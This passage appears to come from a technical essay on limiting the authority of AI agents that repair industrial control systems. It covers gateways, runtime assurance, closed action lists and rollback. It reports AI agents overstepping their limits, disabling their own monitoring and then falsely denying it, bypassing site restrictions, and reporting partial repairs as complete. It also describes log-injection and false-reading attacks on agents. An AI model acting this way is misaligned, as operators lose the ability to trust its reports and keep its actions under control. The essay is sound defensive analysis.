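Partial repairs may be the most misleading failures. Twelve of the tasks in *Incident-Arena* had more than one planted fault. In 595 attempts at these tasks, the agent made only part of the correct repair, and in 549 of those it reported that the work was complete. If a pump had both a failed sensor and a wrong setting, an operator who trusted such a report would put the pump back into service with one fault still present.

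Trial and error is also more practical in a data centre, where an agent can try three fixes in ten minutes and some agents, such as STRATUS, can undo a failed attempt. In a plant, each attempt affects the water, so the second has to start from whatever state the first left the tank in.

### Limits that disappear from the agent's notes

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. During a long job, the software around the model makes room by replacing earlier text with a summary. The summary tends to record what the agent has done and what remains, but it may leave out what the agent must not do.

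*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents take forbidden actions during ordinary office and IT work. The researchers ran five AI models a total of 1,800 times, using simulated tools, on jobs in 16 areas ranging from sorting email to restoring a database. Every job was legitimate and had a permitted way to finish it, and no attacker was involved. The researchers varied whether the agent was under time or performance pressure, whether its limits were still in its context, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. They counted a violation only if the agent carried out a forbidden action that had a real effect in the simulation.

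The first 1,200 runs covered six of the areas. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, averaged over both levels of pressure.

| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the context | 0% | 9% |
| Limits missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the first column follow from the design, since an agent cannot do what its tools do not allow. They are a good argument for enforcing limits outside the model. In the bottom right cell, pressure raised the rate from 49% to 61%, a much smaller effect than the lack of limits had.

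Ying and colleagues also tested agents under pressure in ten further areas. The agents broke the limits in 62% of runs when the limits were missing, and in 0% when the same jobs were repeated with the limits restored. The researchers then tested whether summarising itself caused the violations. On four of the jobs, the violation rate was 0% with a summary that kept the limits and 87% with one that dropped them. Those four jobs were among the most prone to violations, so the rate for a typical job would be lower than 87%.

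In one of the four, the agent was supposed to prepare to roll back a production system to its previous version, then wait for the release owner's approval. The summary kept the goal and the version to restore but left out the approval requirement, and the agent carried out the rollback in all 25 runs. A similar omission can happen at a shift handover if the night shift tells the day shift that a pump needs restarting but not that a technician is working on it.

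The experiment measures how far an agent stays within its limits without a reminder, and that varied widely. In the ten further areas, the best of the five models broke the limits in 30% of runs and the worst in 92%. The researchers removed the limits deliberately, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens in practice. They call the result a loss of control, which is a little strong because the agent no longer had a copy of the rule. The 9% in the table is a separate concern because those agents could still read their limits.

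### False readings

An attacker may be able to misuse a remediation agent without logging in to it. The KTH agent bases its decisions on packet counts, which anybody who can send packets across the network can change. An intruder who cannot break into a PLC could imitate the traffic of an attack on it, and the agent might respond by restarting the tank process, which would interrupt the plant. A patient intruder could also hide a real attack by keeping the traffic looking routine. None of the three attackers in the study tried to mislead the agent in either way.

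Agents that use language models can also be misled through the logs they read, because outsiders can write some of the text in them. If somebody tries to log in with a false username, for instance, the log usually records whatever they typed. Pasquini and colleagues (2025) exploited this on test systems in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*. They sent requests that were bound to cause errors and worded them so that the logs contained a plausible but false explanation with a harmful remedy. Agents that read the logs to diagnose the errors could be led to apply the remedy.

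Giving an agent read-only access to its measurements, as Fu and colleagues did, stops the agent from altering them but doesn't protect it from readings that were already false when they arrived. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, showed operators recordings of normal readings while it changed how the machines ran. An agent given such readings could diagnose a fault that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

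Physics provides a partial check on sensor readings. If water enters a tank at q cubic metres per second, nothing leaves it, and the floor area is A square metres, the level must rise by q/A metres every second. If the flow meter shows water coming in but the level reading stays flat, an instrument is wrong or water is escaping. An agent should not change a trigger level until somebody knows which. The check fails if an attacker can falsify both readings consistently, which is easier when both pass through the same PLC.

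### Routine instructions read as permission

In October 2026 two leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had overstepped during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. In the two cases at OpenAI, the agents weakened the monitoring meant to detect misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in both, the agent considered whether to keep the safeguard, then interpreted a routine coding instruction as permission to weaken it.

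On 3 October, an OpenAI agent that was repairing software switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Somebody had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat system, and it applied that instruction to the alerts too. In the second case, discovered three days later, an agent that was moving a program to match an existing example removed the program's monitor, then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases in which agents started software with monitoring switched off.

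Unlike the agents in Ying and colleagues' experiment, which could no longer see their limits, these agents could see the safeguard and reasoned their way past it, so a better summary would not have helped.

The other company, Anthropic, reported agents that worked around restrictions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data or on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and notified the agencies.

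Anthropic regards these cases as much less severe than some earlier ones, in which Claude acted on real systems during cyberattack exercises. For one of those, Anthropic edited the record of the model's work to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But a remediation agent would probably be trained and tested mostly on replicas, and its owner would need some evidence that it acts differently on real equipment.

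These incidents all happened in office IT or on websites, and they don't give a failure rate any more than the records of failed plant changes do. But they show how an ordinary request could go wrong in a plant. If a supervisor asked for nuisance alarms to be kept quiet during the night's maintenance, an operator would understand that the high-level alarm on the chemical tank has to stay on. An agent that interpreted the request the way the OpenAI agent interpreted its instruction about messages might switch that alarm off too. If it then denied having done so, the day shift would find out only from a record made independently of the agent.

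*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations rather than relying on clearer instructions alone.

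## What limits on an agent's authority can be enforced?

Cutting off an agent's web access works whether or not the agent understands why. Owners need limits that work the same way inside a plant, where an agent that misreads an instruction could stop a pump. Engineers have long experience with such limits because plants and power grids already contain machines that act without human approval.

### Machines that act alone

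A safety instrumented system, for example, shuts a chemical reactor's feed valve if the pressure passes its limit. Nobody approves the shutdown at that moment, because engineers decided on it when they designed the system.

Power grids have a cruder remedy, called underfrequency load shedding. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 hertz. If it falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. According to the Western Interstate Energy Board (2016), these disconnections start at 59.5 hertz in western North America, and the frequency reaches its lowest point within seconds of the failure. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* requires planners to design for shortfalls of up to 25%, for example when customers want 10,000 megawatts and generators supply 7,500. Planners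 must simulate such shortfalls at least every five years to check that the frequency would stay within set bounds.

A remedial action scheme, by definition, responds to "predetermined system conditions". NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) gives the example of a power station with two lines, neither of which can carry its full output alone. If one line fails, the scheme reduces the station's output to a safe level. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, counted 552 such schemes in North America in about 2016.

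Five conditions make it reasonable to let these machines act alone. An agent that composes its own changes fails to meet most of them.

| Condition | Existing automatic machines | An agent that composes its own changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of actions | Shut this valve, open that breaker | Not met: nobody knows the action until the agent writes it |
| Known safe result | Engineers studied the result beforehand | Not met: a new fix may leave the plant in a state nobody has studied |
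| Too little time for a person | Often seconds | Rarely met: most patches can wait weeks, though an attack in progress may not |
| Analysis of malfunction | Engineers worked out what an accidental operation would do | Not met for the fix, but possible for the agent's permissions |
| Periodic testing | The same function, tested repeatedly | Partly met: the owner can test the agent, but its next fix will be different |

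People can do the job when they have enough time. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains that the relevant standard allows a safety system to include an operator's response to an alarm.

The NERC condition most worth copying is the analysis of malfunction. If a single component malfunctions and sets off a remedial action scheme by accident, NERC requires that the grid stay stable, that failures not cascade, and that equipment and voltages stay within their limits. Only schemes too small to cause widespread trouble are exempt from this detailed analysis. The owner does not have to predict why the component would fail. A plant's owner can analyze an agent the same way, by assuming that it sends the worst command its credentials allow at the worst moment. If the plant can tolerate that, the agent's error rate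 matters much less.

Henneberg and Erwin mention two-out-of-three voting as a protection against accidental operation. If three independent detectors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least two give one at the same time is about 0.03%. Three copies of one AI model reading the same logs are not independent, so a vote among them would help much less.

Testing matters because a safety system can fail without anyone noticing until it is needed. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains that the chance of a hidden failure grows between tests. If hidden failures occur at a rate of λ a year and engineers test every T years, the average chance that the system will not work when needed is roughly λT/2. With one hidden failure every 50 years, that chance is about 1% if tests are yearly and 6% if they are every six years. Six years is the longest interval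 NERC allows between functional tests of most remedial action schemes. An agent's behaviour can change when its supplier updates the model, so its owner would have to test it after every update as well as on a schedule.

A remedial action scheme also needs a new review when its owner changes what it monitors, what it does or how its logic works. The regional body that oversees the grid has up to four months to review the change, and the owner must resolve any problem that body finds before using the new version. But NERC exempts two kinds of change that a remediation agent might well propose. An owner may correct an existing error in the logic, and may change a trigger level, for example from 500 to 450 megawatts, if nothing else changes. These exemptions are reasonable for engineers who have studied the grid, but an agent could use the first to rewrite logic it had wrongly diagnosed as faulty.

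### A trusted controller in reserve

A simple, predictable machine can also supervise a less predictable one. Under runtime assurance, an untrusted controller runs the equipment while a trusted one is ready to take over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a turn in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled the jet up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

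The takeover has to happen before the plant breaks any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

The best-known form of runtime assurance is Simplex, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes as a 20-year-old architecture for process control. It has an untrusted controller, a trusted controller and a decision module that chooses between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out the rule for choosing. A state of the plant is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the trusted controller could take over there and keep the plant admissible from then on:

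R = {x : if the trusted controller takes over at x, every later state is admissible}

The decision module lets the untrusted controller act only while the plant is far enough inside R that one more cycle cannot take it outside R.

In the water testbed, the trusted controller could be a device that does nothing except close the first tank's inlet valve. Let h be the water level and H the level at which harm begins. Water enters at q cubic metres per second, the tank's floor area is A square metres, the valve takes τ seconds to close, and the decision module checks the level every ε seconds. If the valve is fully open and no water leaves the tank, the level is recoverable as long as

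h ≤ H − qτ/A

The module must allow for the water that enters before its next check, so it closes the valve when

h > H − q(τ + ε)/A

Rule 1 of the testbed's program needs the same margin. With illustrative values of H = 1.2 metres, q = 0.01, A = 2, τ = 10 and ε = 1, the module closes the valve at 1.145 metres. Below that level, an AI system could adjust the inflow in any way without causing an overflow.

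The freedom this leaves the AI depends on what engineers can prove about the trusted controller. If they can guarantee only that the valve closes within 40 seconds, the module has to act at 0.995 metres, and the AI loses 15 centimetres of usable tank. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots by calculating the safe region for current conditions while the robot is running. The equivalent for the tank would be to use the measured inflow instead of the highest possible inflow. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the backup controller, which could help plants because few have such proofs.

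Simplex suits set points because changing one doesn't affect any term in the calculation that determines when the valve closes. If the AI sets a target level of 1.5 metres, the valve still closes at 1.145 metres. A software change can alter that calculation. For example, new firmware that lengthened the module's cycle from 1 second to 5 would raise the necessary margin from 5.5 to 7.5 centimetres, but the module would still use 5.5. A blocked connection could also cut off the level reading, or an edit could delete the instruction to close the valve. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the safety guarantee holds only if the trusted controller and the decision module both run correctly.

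The module also relies on a maximum filling rate, which gives it time to step in. Software has no equivalent limit, because one edit can turn a correct program into a dangerous one.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when they change the untrusted controller. In principle, an agent could rewrite that controller repeatedly, provided that the trusted controller and decision module ran on separate hardware with their own sensor and valve. HSE recommends keeping control and safety functions independent wherever reasonably practicable. In the testbed, however, the rule that protects the pump from running dry is in the same program as the rule it overrides, so an agent able to edit one could edit both.

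### A short list of permitted changes

Where Simplex does not fit, the owner can limit the changes themselves. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, built a system that does this for cloud services. Three AI agents diagnose a fault, plan a repair and review the plan, but none of them can touch the services. They can only submit requests made up of seven actions:

- restart a service
- divert traffic away from it
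- restore the traffic
- cut off a failing dependency
- limit the rate of requests
- add or remove capacity
- go back to an earlier configuration

A small trusted program, called the kernel, checks each request from an agent and carries it out if it passes. The list of actions that agents can request does not include running an arbitrary command.

Each action has a label that specifies how the kernel should recover if the action fails, for instance by repeating it or performing the opposite action. The kernel refuses irreversible actions unless an operator authorises them separately. It also checks that the target is among the services the fault affects and that no other repair is using it. When the kernel refuses a request, it returns the reason, and the planning agent can try again up to three times.

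Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. These are the results for simulated incidents and for live tests on one application:

| What the agents could use | Harm in 100 simulated incidents | Harm in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command-line tools | 77% | 90% of 30 |
| The seven actions | 24% | 0 of 30 |
| The seven actions, with a reviewing agent | 4% | 0 of 50 |

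The live results are encouraging but come from small samples. Zero harmful repairs in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 12%, and zero in 50 with a rate as high as 7%. The simulation used a pessimistic model of how damage spreads, so its 24% may be too high. It still points to the risk of a permitted action at the wrong time, which the list cannot prevent.

The kernel also depends on a map of which services rely on each other, which the system infers from records of their traffic. In one test, the map included 94% of the real dependencies. With only half the records, 46% of the links were visible. Missing links are the more dangerous error because they make the system underestimate what a repair will disturb. At the Hatch nuclear plant, the missing link would have been the one from the office computer to the control system. Bindschaedler also assumes that agents make honest mistakes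 and that their data is genuine, so the system does not defend against false log entries. Cloud services are also designed to survive restarts, unlike a chemical process with a half-full tank.

*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, October 2026) makes a similar proposal for operational technology. It describes an AI system that adjusts a plant's defences during an attack by recording more traffic, demanding stronger logins or tightening network boundaries. The system chooses from an action catalogue, a closed list in which each entry specifies the equipment affected, likely side effects, approval needed, maximum duration and how to undo the action. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is specific enough to be an entry, but "Block suspicious traffic" is not because it doesn't specify which traffic to block or for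 how long.

A separate program, the safety shield, checks every choice before it takes effect. If π(b) is the action the AI picks given its belief b about the state of the plant, and Σ is the shield's verdict, then

executed action = π(b) if Σ(π(b), b) = 1, and otherwise a safe fallback

Ghanem argues that penalising unsafe actions in training is not enough, because a penalty only discourages them. The shield forbids certain actions, including active scans of fragile PLCs, unauthorised changes to safety systems and anything that delays control traffic too much. The fallback might be to leave the defences as they are.

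Ghanem tested the system on 1,000 simulated attacks against a factory with 74 devices. Attackers reached the physical process in 3.3% of them, compared with 24.7% under fixed defences and 7.1% under simple automatic rules. These differences do not measure the shield's effect, because all the strategies obeyed the same hard limits. The published results also do not include how many unsafe actions the shield blocked or missed. The shield is independent of the AI's choice, but the formula shows that both rely on the same belief b. If an intruder falsified the readings behind that belief, the AI might choose a harmful action and the shield might allow it.

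### How much, how fast and for how long

A permitted action can still do too much damage if the agent applies it everywhere at once. Limits on scope, rate and duration address this, provided that something other than the agent tracks its actions against those limits.

A limit on scope names the devices an action may affect. A limit on rate reduces how far a mistake spreads before somebody notices it. If a fault takes eight hours to show, an agent that makes six changes an hour will make about 48 more changes in that time, whereas an agent limited to one change a day will make none. Bindschaedler's system restarts at most five services in parallel and flags any group larger than 30 for review. Raising or lowering these limits by half did not affect the harm rate in the experiments, which suggests that the choice of permitted actions mattered more there. However, those services recovered in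 about a minute, and equipment that recovers more slowly probably needs stricter limits.

A time limit works well when the agent blocks a connection that might carry a reading some controller needs. The firewall should remove the block itself, in case the agent has crashed or lost its own access. A time limit works less well when the agent blocks remote access, because the attacker can come back when the block expires. A person should decide when to reopen that connection.

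Owners with many similar sites can also stage a rollout, installing a change on a few devices and watching them before going further. A faulty file like CrowdStrike's would then crash only the first few. Suppose a utility has 100 pumping stations, and a patch causes trouble only in the 10% with an older type of valve. If the utility starts with six stations chosen at random, the chance that none of them has the old valve is about

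0.9⁶ = 53%

With 26 stations, the chance that none has the old valve falls to about 4%. This is a little below 0.9²⁶ because each station drawn without the old valve makes the next one more likely to have it. Choosing at least one station with each type of valve would be better still. The wait between stages also matters, because a day could easily be too short to reveal a fault like the swapped rules 3 and 4, which does no harm until the first tank runs low.

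A small plant may have only a main and a standby unit of each device. An agent should never change both before the owner knows that the first change worked. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of disabling a controller, and an unpatched controller has a 0.1% chance of failing during the trial week. Patching only one controller gives a 0.002% chance of losing both that week. Patching both at once could raise that chance to 2%, because the same fault would disable both.

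A lock shared by the two devices can enforce this, so that work on one blocks work on the other. Bindschaedler's kernel already uses locks to prevent simultaneous repairs to a service, but releases them when the repair is finished. The plant's lock would have to last through the trial week. It would also have to stop automatic copying between the two devices. Such copying put the suspect records on the Olympic pipeline's standby computer.

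### Enforcing limits on controllers that obey anyone

Many control protocols, such as Modbus, predate concern about commands from intruders. Modbus was introduced in 1979 and is still common. A basic Modbus message contains a device address, a code for reading or writing, and the data. It does not identify or authenticate a user, so a PLC that accepts a new trigger level from an engineer will accept the same message from an agent. The owner therefore cannot give the engineer and the agent different permissions on the PLC itself.

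The limit therefore has to be enforced at a gateway, a separate device that all of the agent's commands must pass through. The gateway can check which PLC a message is for, which value it would change and whether the new value is within range. For example, it could let the agent set a target level between 0.8 and 1.1 metres and reject everything else. Ghanem warns that detailed inspection adds delay, so the gateway belongs between the agent and the plant, where a delay or breakdown does not interrupt messages between controllers.

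A gateway is much less useful for control programs. It can allow or block a download, and perhaps check that an engineer signed the file, but it can't detect that rules 3 and 4 have been swapped. It also offers no protection if the agent can bypass it, for example with a shared password for the engineering workstation.

The agent must not be able to alter the gateway's rules, the action catalogue, the map of dependencies or the alarms that report its own actions. OpenAI's agents switched off monitoring because they had the access to do it. A physical key switch is the simplest way to block such changes, although the Triton intruders found one left in the wrong position. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) notes that logs can prove what happened, but not that a control held. The owner should therefore test the gateway by sending it forbidden commands, preferably when the plant is shut down.

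### Permissions for a small water plant

Consider a plant with two PLCs, two operator screens, a SCADA server, an engineering workstation and a separate safety system for its chlorine supply. A firewall separates it from the office and the internet. Engineers have checked 12 connections that cross the firewall, including remote access, and found that the process can run without any one of them for an hour. The owner might give an agent these permissions:

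| Remedy | What the agent may do alone | What a person must decide | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | Block remote access, and one of the other 11 connections for up to an hour | Reopening remote access; any other block | The firewall accepts only these requests and times the hour itself |
| Reset a host | Restart one operator screen if the other is working | Restarting the server, workstation or a PLC | The gateway offers no other restart command |
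| Install a patch | Install a vendor-approved patch on the first operator screen | Patching the second screen a week later; patching anything else | The update server withholds the patch from other machines |
| Update firmware | Prepare the files and test them on a bench | Every installation, one PLC at a time | The PLCs' key switches stay in "Run" |
| Edit control logic | Draft an edit and simulate it | Every edit to a live PLC | The key switches, and a gateway that blocks program downloads |
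| Alter a safety limit | Give advice | Every alteration | The gateway rejects new trigger levels from the agent; the chlorine system has no connection to the agent |

The table covers only changes, not ordinary operation such as moving a set point within its permitted range.

The permissions are narrow enough for an engineer to check completely. Remote access is either open or blocked, and the agent can block at most one of the other 11 connections at a time. On the operator screens, it can do nothing, restart either one, or patch the first. That makes 2 × 12 × 4 = 96 combinations, including the one in which the agent does nothing. The engineer can check what would happen if the agent chose each of the other 95 at the worst moment. Some pairs of connections may be unsafe to block together, even though each is safe to block alone, and the firewall can then reject those pairs.

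If an agent blocks remote access while a supplier's engineer is loading a new program into a PLC, the interrupted download could leave the PLC stopped. But the session might belong to an intruder, in which case the agent should block it. While the PLC's key switch is in "Run", nobody can load a program remotely, so the agent can safely cut the connection. When somebody has turned the key for planned work, the firewall can refuse the agent's request and alert the person at the cabinet instead.

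### What if the right fix is not on the list?

A closed list of permitted actions may omit the one that would help in an emergency, because emergencies are often new. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, for example, was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Automatic load shedding operated but could not stop it. Shunt reactors can lower the voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand, and about 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was still unconnected when the collapse began.

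The predetermined response failed in this case, but an agent free to improvise would probably not have done better. Only 24 seconds passed between the first major loss of generation and the loss of the power lines to France and Morocco. Bindschaedler's agents needed about 13 seconds just to diagnose a fault in a small test application, plan a repair and review it. The useful remedy was also already known. ENTSO-E recommends updating the automatic defence plans to handle fast voltage changes, which means adding an action to the list after engineers have studied it.

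When an emergency lasts for hours, the agent can propose a new fix and a person can decide on it. A closed list of permitted actions is hardest to defend for a small utility with nobody on duty at 3 a.m. and an intruder as fast as the AI model in Booz Allen's test, because the list could take away the utility's only chance to respond. The owner can reduce that risk by including a few blunt actions, such as disconnecting the whole plant from the internet, after checking that the plant can run without it. This preparation is especially important under Ghanem's scheme, whose shield forbids changes to network boundaries during an emergency unless the owner has approved them in advance.

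An open list can also lose the owner money, in ordinary weeks as well as emergencies. Suppose that once every ten years, an agent with unlimited authority would have a 50% chance of preventing a $5 million loss. That authority is worth an average of $250,000 a year. If the agent also uses it to make 200 routine changes a year, and each bad change costs $4 million, the expected losses exceed the benefit when more than about 1 change in 3,200 goes wrong.

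To avoid that drawback, the owner could let the agent act outside the list during emergencies, but a person would have to declare them. An agent that could declare an emergency itself could give itself unlimited authority at any time. Someone who is awake to declare an emergency can usually review the proposed fix as well.

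## When can a change be undone in time?

Limits on an agent's authority reduce the harm it can do, but it can still take a permitted action at the wrong moment. The usual remedy in computing is rollback, which returns a system to its earlier configuration. If an engineer loads a faulty program into the water plant's PLC, she can reload the old one, but that won't remove the water already in the tank, which may be almost full by then.

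### The program goes back but the water does not

*Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the data inside a controller from the physical condition of the plant, such as the speed of a motor. A controller can restore its data from a saved copy, but returning the plant to an earlier condition is usually expensive and, for some processes, impossible.

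Write c for the configuration and x for the physical state. A faulty change replaces c with c′, and while c′ is running the plant moves from x to x′. Rollback then produces

(c, x′)

and not the original (c, x). Often this is good enough. If the tank is only a little fuller than before, the old program closes the inlet valve at the usual level and the plant recovers by itself. But engineers designed c for a certain range of levels, pressures and temperatures, and if x′ lies outside that range, the old program may not be able to bring the plant back.

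A change is reversible if restoring the old configuration leaves no physical effect that matters. It is compensable if some effect remains but a further action, called a compensating action, can offset it. For example, if a change stops the pump for ten minutes, the second tank runs low, but extra pumping refills it. A change is irreversible if nothing can offset its effect.

A change that can be undone may become irreversible within minutes. Suppose a faulty program adds too much chlorine to a tank of drinking water. Operators can dilute or drain the water while it is still in the tank, but not after customers have drunk it.

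| Remedy | How to restore the configuration | What may remain | Usual class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | Delete the firewall rule | Effects of the readings and commands that did not arrive | Reversible |
| Reset a host | Not possible, because nobody can undo a restart | Lost settings; whatever the process did meanwhile | Compensable |
| Install a patch | Restore a copy of the old disk | Gaps in the recorded data | Reversible |
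| Update firmware | Reinstall the old version, if the device accepts it | A device that will not start | Sometimes irreversible |
| Edit control logic | Reload the old program | Misplaced water, wrong doses, a damaged pump | Compensable at best, if the fault has acted |
| Alter a safety limit | Put the old number back | Nothing, until the process crosses the old limit | Reversible until then |

An owner should not assume that a reversible change is safe. For example, restoring an old safety limit takes seconds, but someone must first notice that the new one is wrong.

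### Where compensating actions come from

The idea of compensating actions comes from databases. A long transaction, such as booking several flights while the customer thinks about each one, normally locks the records it uses until it finishes, so other customers have to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into short transactions that release their records as they go. They called the whole job a saga. For each transaction T, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction C, and the database guarantees that one of two sequences will happen:

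T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

If the fourth booking fails, the system cancels the third, the second and the first, in that order.

A compensating transaction cancels a booking by subtracting one from the current number of reserved seats. It must not write back the old number, because other customers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime. An agent would make the same mistake if it reloaded last night's complete PLC program after an engineer corrected a trigger level this morning, because the reload would erase the correction. The agent should reverse only its own change, or first check that nobody has made another.

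Garcia-Molina and Salem accept that some actions are hard to compensate for. You can follow a mistaken letter with a second letter, or stop payment on a cheque, but you may be unable to compensate for firing a missile. A compensating transaction can also fail, for instance because of a bug, and then the system can neither finish the job nor undo it. They suggest having an alternative version of the transaction ready or calling a programmer. Waiting for a programmer does little harm in a database, because the unfinished saga holds no locks, but in a plant a tank may keep filling during the wait.

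In forward recovery, the system completes the missing steps instead of undoing the earlier ones. This may be the only choice for a device that has lost half of its old firmware.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies sagas to AI agents. The owner classifies each action beforehand as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and an agent needs explicit authorisation for non-compensable actions. Permission to take an action includes permission to compensate for it later. This rule is sensible for most standing authorisations, since a plant should not have to wait for a signature at 3 a.m. to undo a firewall rule that has cut off a level reading. However, reopening remote access during an attack should still require a person's approval.

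### Undo and try again

The most developed undo system for AI agents comes from cloud computing. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that detects, diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud services without human help. Its safety rule, transactional no-regression, is meant to ensure that a failed repair never leaves the service worse than before.

The rule needs a measure of how bad things are. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state s as

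μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are weights. A total crash counts as infinitely severe. Each repair then follows a fixed procedure:

1. Record the current state.
2. Run the planned commands in order.
3. Measure the severity again. If it is no higher than before, keep the repair.
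4. Otherwise, undo every command, starting with the most recent.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions: only one agent may change the system at a time, undo restores the recorded state exactly, and no repair is longer than 20 commands. Under these assumptions, the severity after each attempt is never above its initial value, because the system keeps only repairs that have not raised the severity, and undoing a rejected repair returns the service to its state before the repair.

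To make exact undo plausible, STRATUS rejects any command that has no matching undo command, or replaces it with one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, especially when an application has its own internal state or has already affected something outside the system.

With GPT-4o, an AI model from 2024, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems on one benchmark when it could undo failed attempts and try again. It solved 2 with only one attempt per problem, and 3 with repeated attempts but no undo. Most of the benefit of retrying therefore came from starting each attempt with a clean system. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems with or without undo. In eight of these problems, restarting the failed component was enough to clear the planted fault, so there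 was little damage to undo. Chen and colleagues warn that restarts may not fix lasting faults, such as a wrong setting.

In a plant, the assumption of exact undo is the first to fail. Undo restores c but leaves the physical state at x′, and the severity of (c, x′) can be higher than that of (c, x). The proof therefore fails even if the agent restores every file perfectly.

Harm can also happen during the repair. Chen and colleagues give an example in which an agent stops a service, installs a bad version and starts it again. The severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before undo brings it back to 15. The guarantee covers only the first and last values, because the other agents do not see those in between, but a tank would keep filling throughout.

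The other two assumptions do not transfer well either. A lock can keep other agents from making changes, but it should not lock out an operator who needs to close a valve. A limit of 20 commands does not limit time, since a single command to a large valve may take 40 seconds to have its full effect. STRATUS averaged about 14 and 29 minutes per problem on the two benchmarks, often with several failed attempts.

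Severity would also need a new definition, because alerts and unhealthy machines indicate the condition of the computers. A measure for a plant would have to include how close each level, pressure and temperature is to its limit. Even then, a check immediately after the change would accept a program with rules 3 and 4 swapped.

### A reversal for every action

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) uses reversibility to decide when an agent may act without a person's approval. The system responds to intruders on office networks. It may take reversible actions, such as quarantining a mailbox, once a second AI agent has checked the reasoning. Irreversible actions, such as wiping data, need a person's approval. For every action it proposes, the agent must also write a script that reverses it, which an analyst can run from the incident record with one click.

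Writing the reversal beforehand is a good rule for a plant, because it exposes actions that can't be reversed. An agent asked to restart a PLC would have to explain how to recover the settings held in non-retentive memory. But a reversal script written by the same agent can contain the same misunderstanding as the change. If the agent does not know that a blocked connection carries the second tank's level, its script will reopen the connection without checking whether that tank has overflowed. Engineers should therefore test both the change and its reversal on the bench.

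Classifying actions as reversible also needs care. Vallabhaneni and colleagues count cutting off a live session as reversible, although the user can't resume that session and can only start a new one. They require approval for disconnecting a host, although reconnecting it is simple. That makes sense if the concern is what happens while the host is offline, but then the rule is based partly on consequences, not just reversibility.

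The paper is also inconsistent about how much the agent may do alone. One part allows it to take reversible actions automatically, while others require a person to approve every configuration change. The tests measured how well the system detected intruders and how quickly it showed an analyst a recommendation (a median of 6.3 seconds), but not whether the reversal scripts worked.

### Steering the plant forward

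If a plant cannot return to its earlier state, somebody has to bring it to a different state that is safe. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 30 papers on doing this after an attack. It defines recovery as moving from a physical state that does not meet a chosen condition to a later one that does. The condition might be that a power grid's voltages are within a safe range, or that a self-driving car has parked on the shoulder of the road. The car does not need to return to where the attack began. Some methods keep the normal controller and correct the data it receives, while others switch to a separate recovery controller, much as Simplex does.

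The controller first has to know where the plant is. When a sensor has failed or its readings are suspect, Kong and colleagues start from the last trustworthy state and use the recorded commands to calculate what has happened since. For a tank, this amounts to

volume now = saved volume + water in − water out

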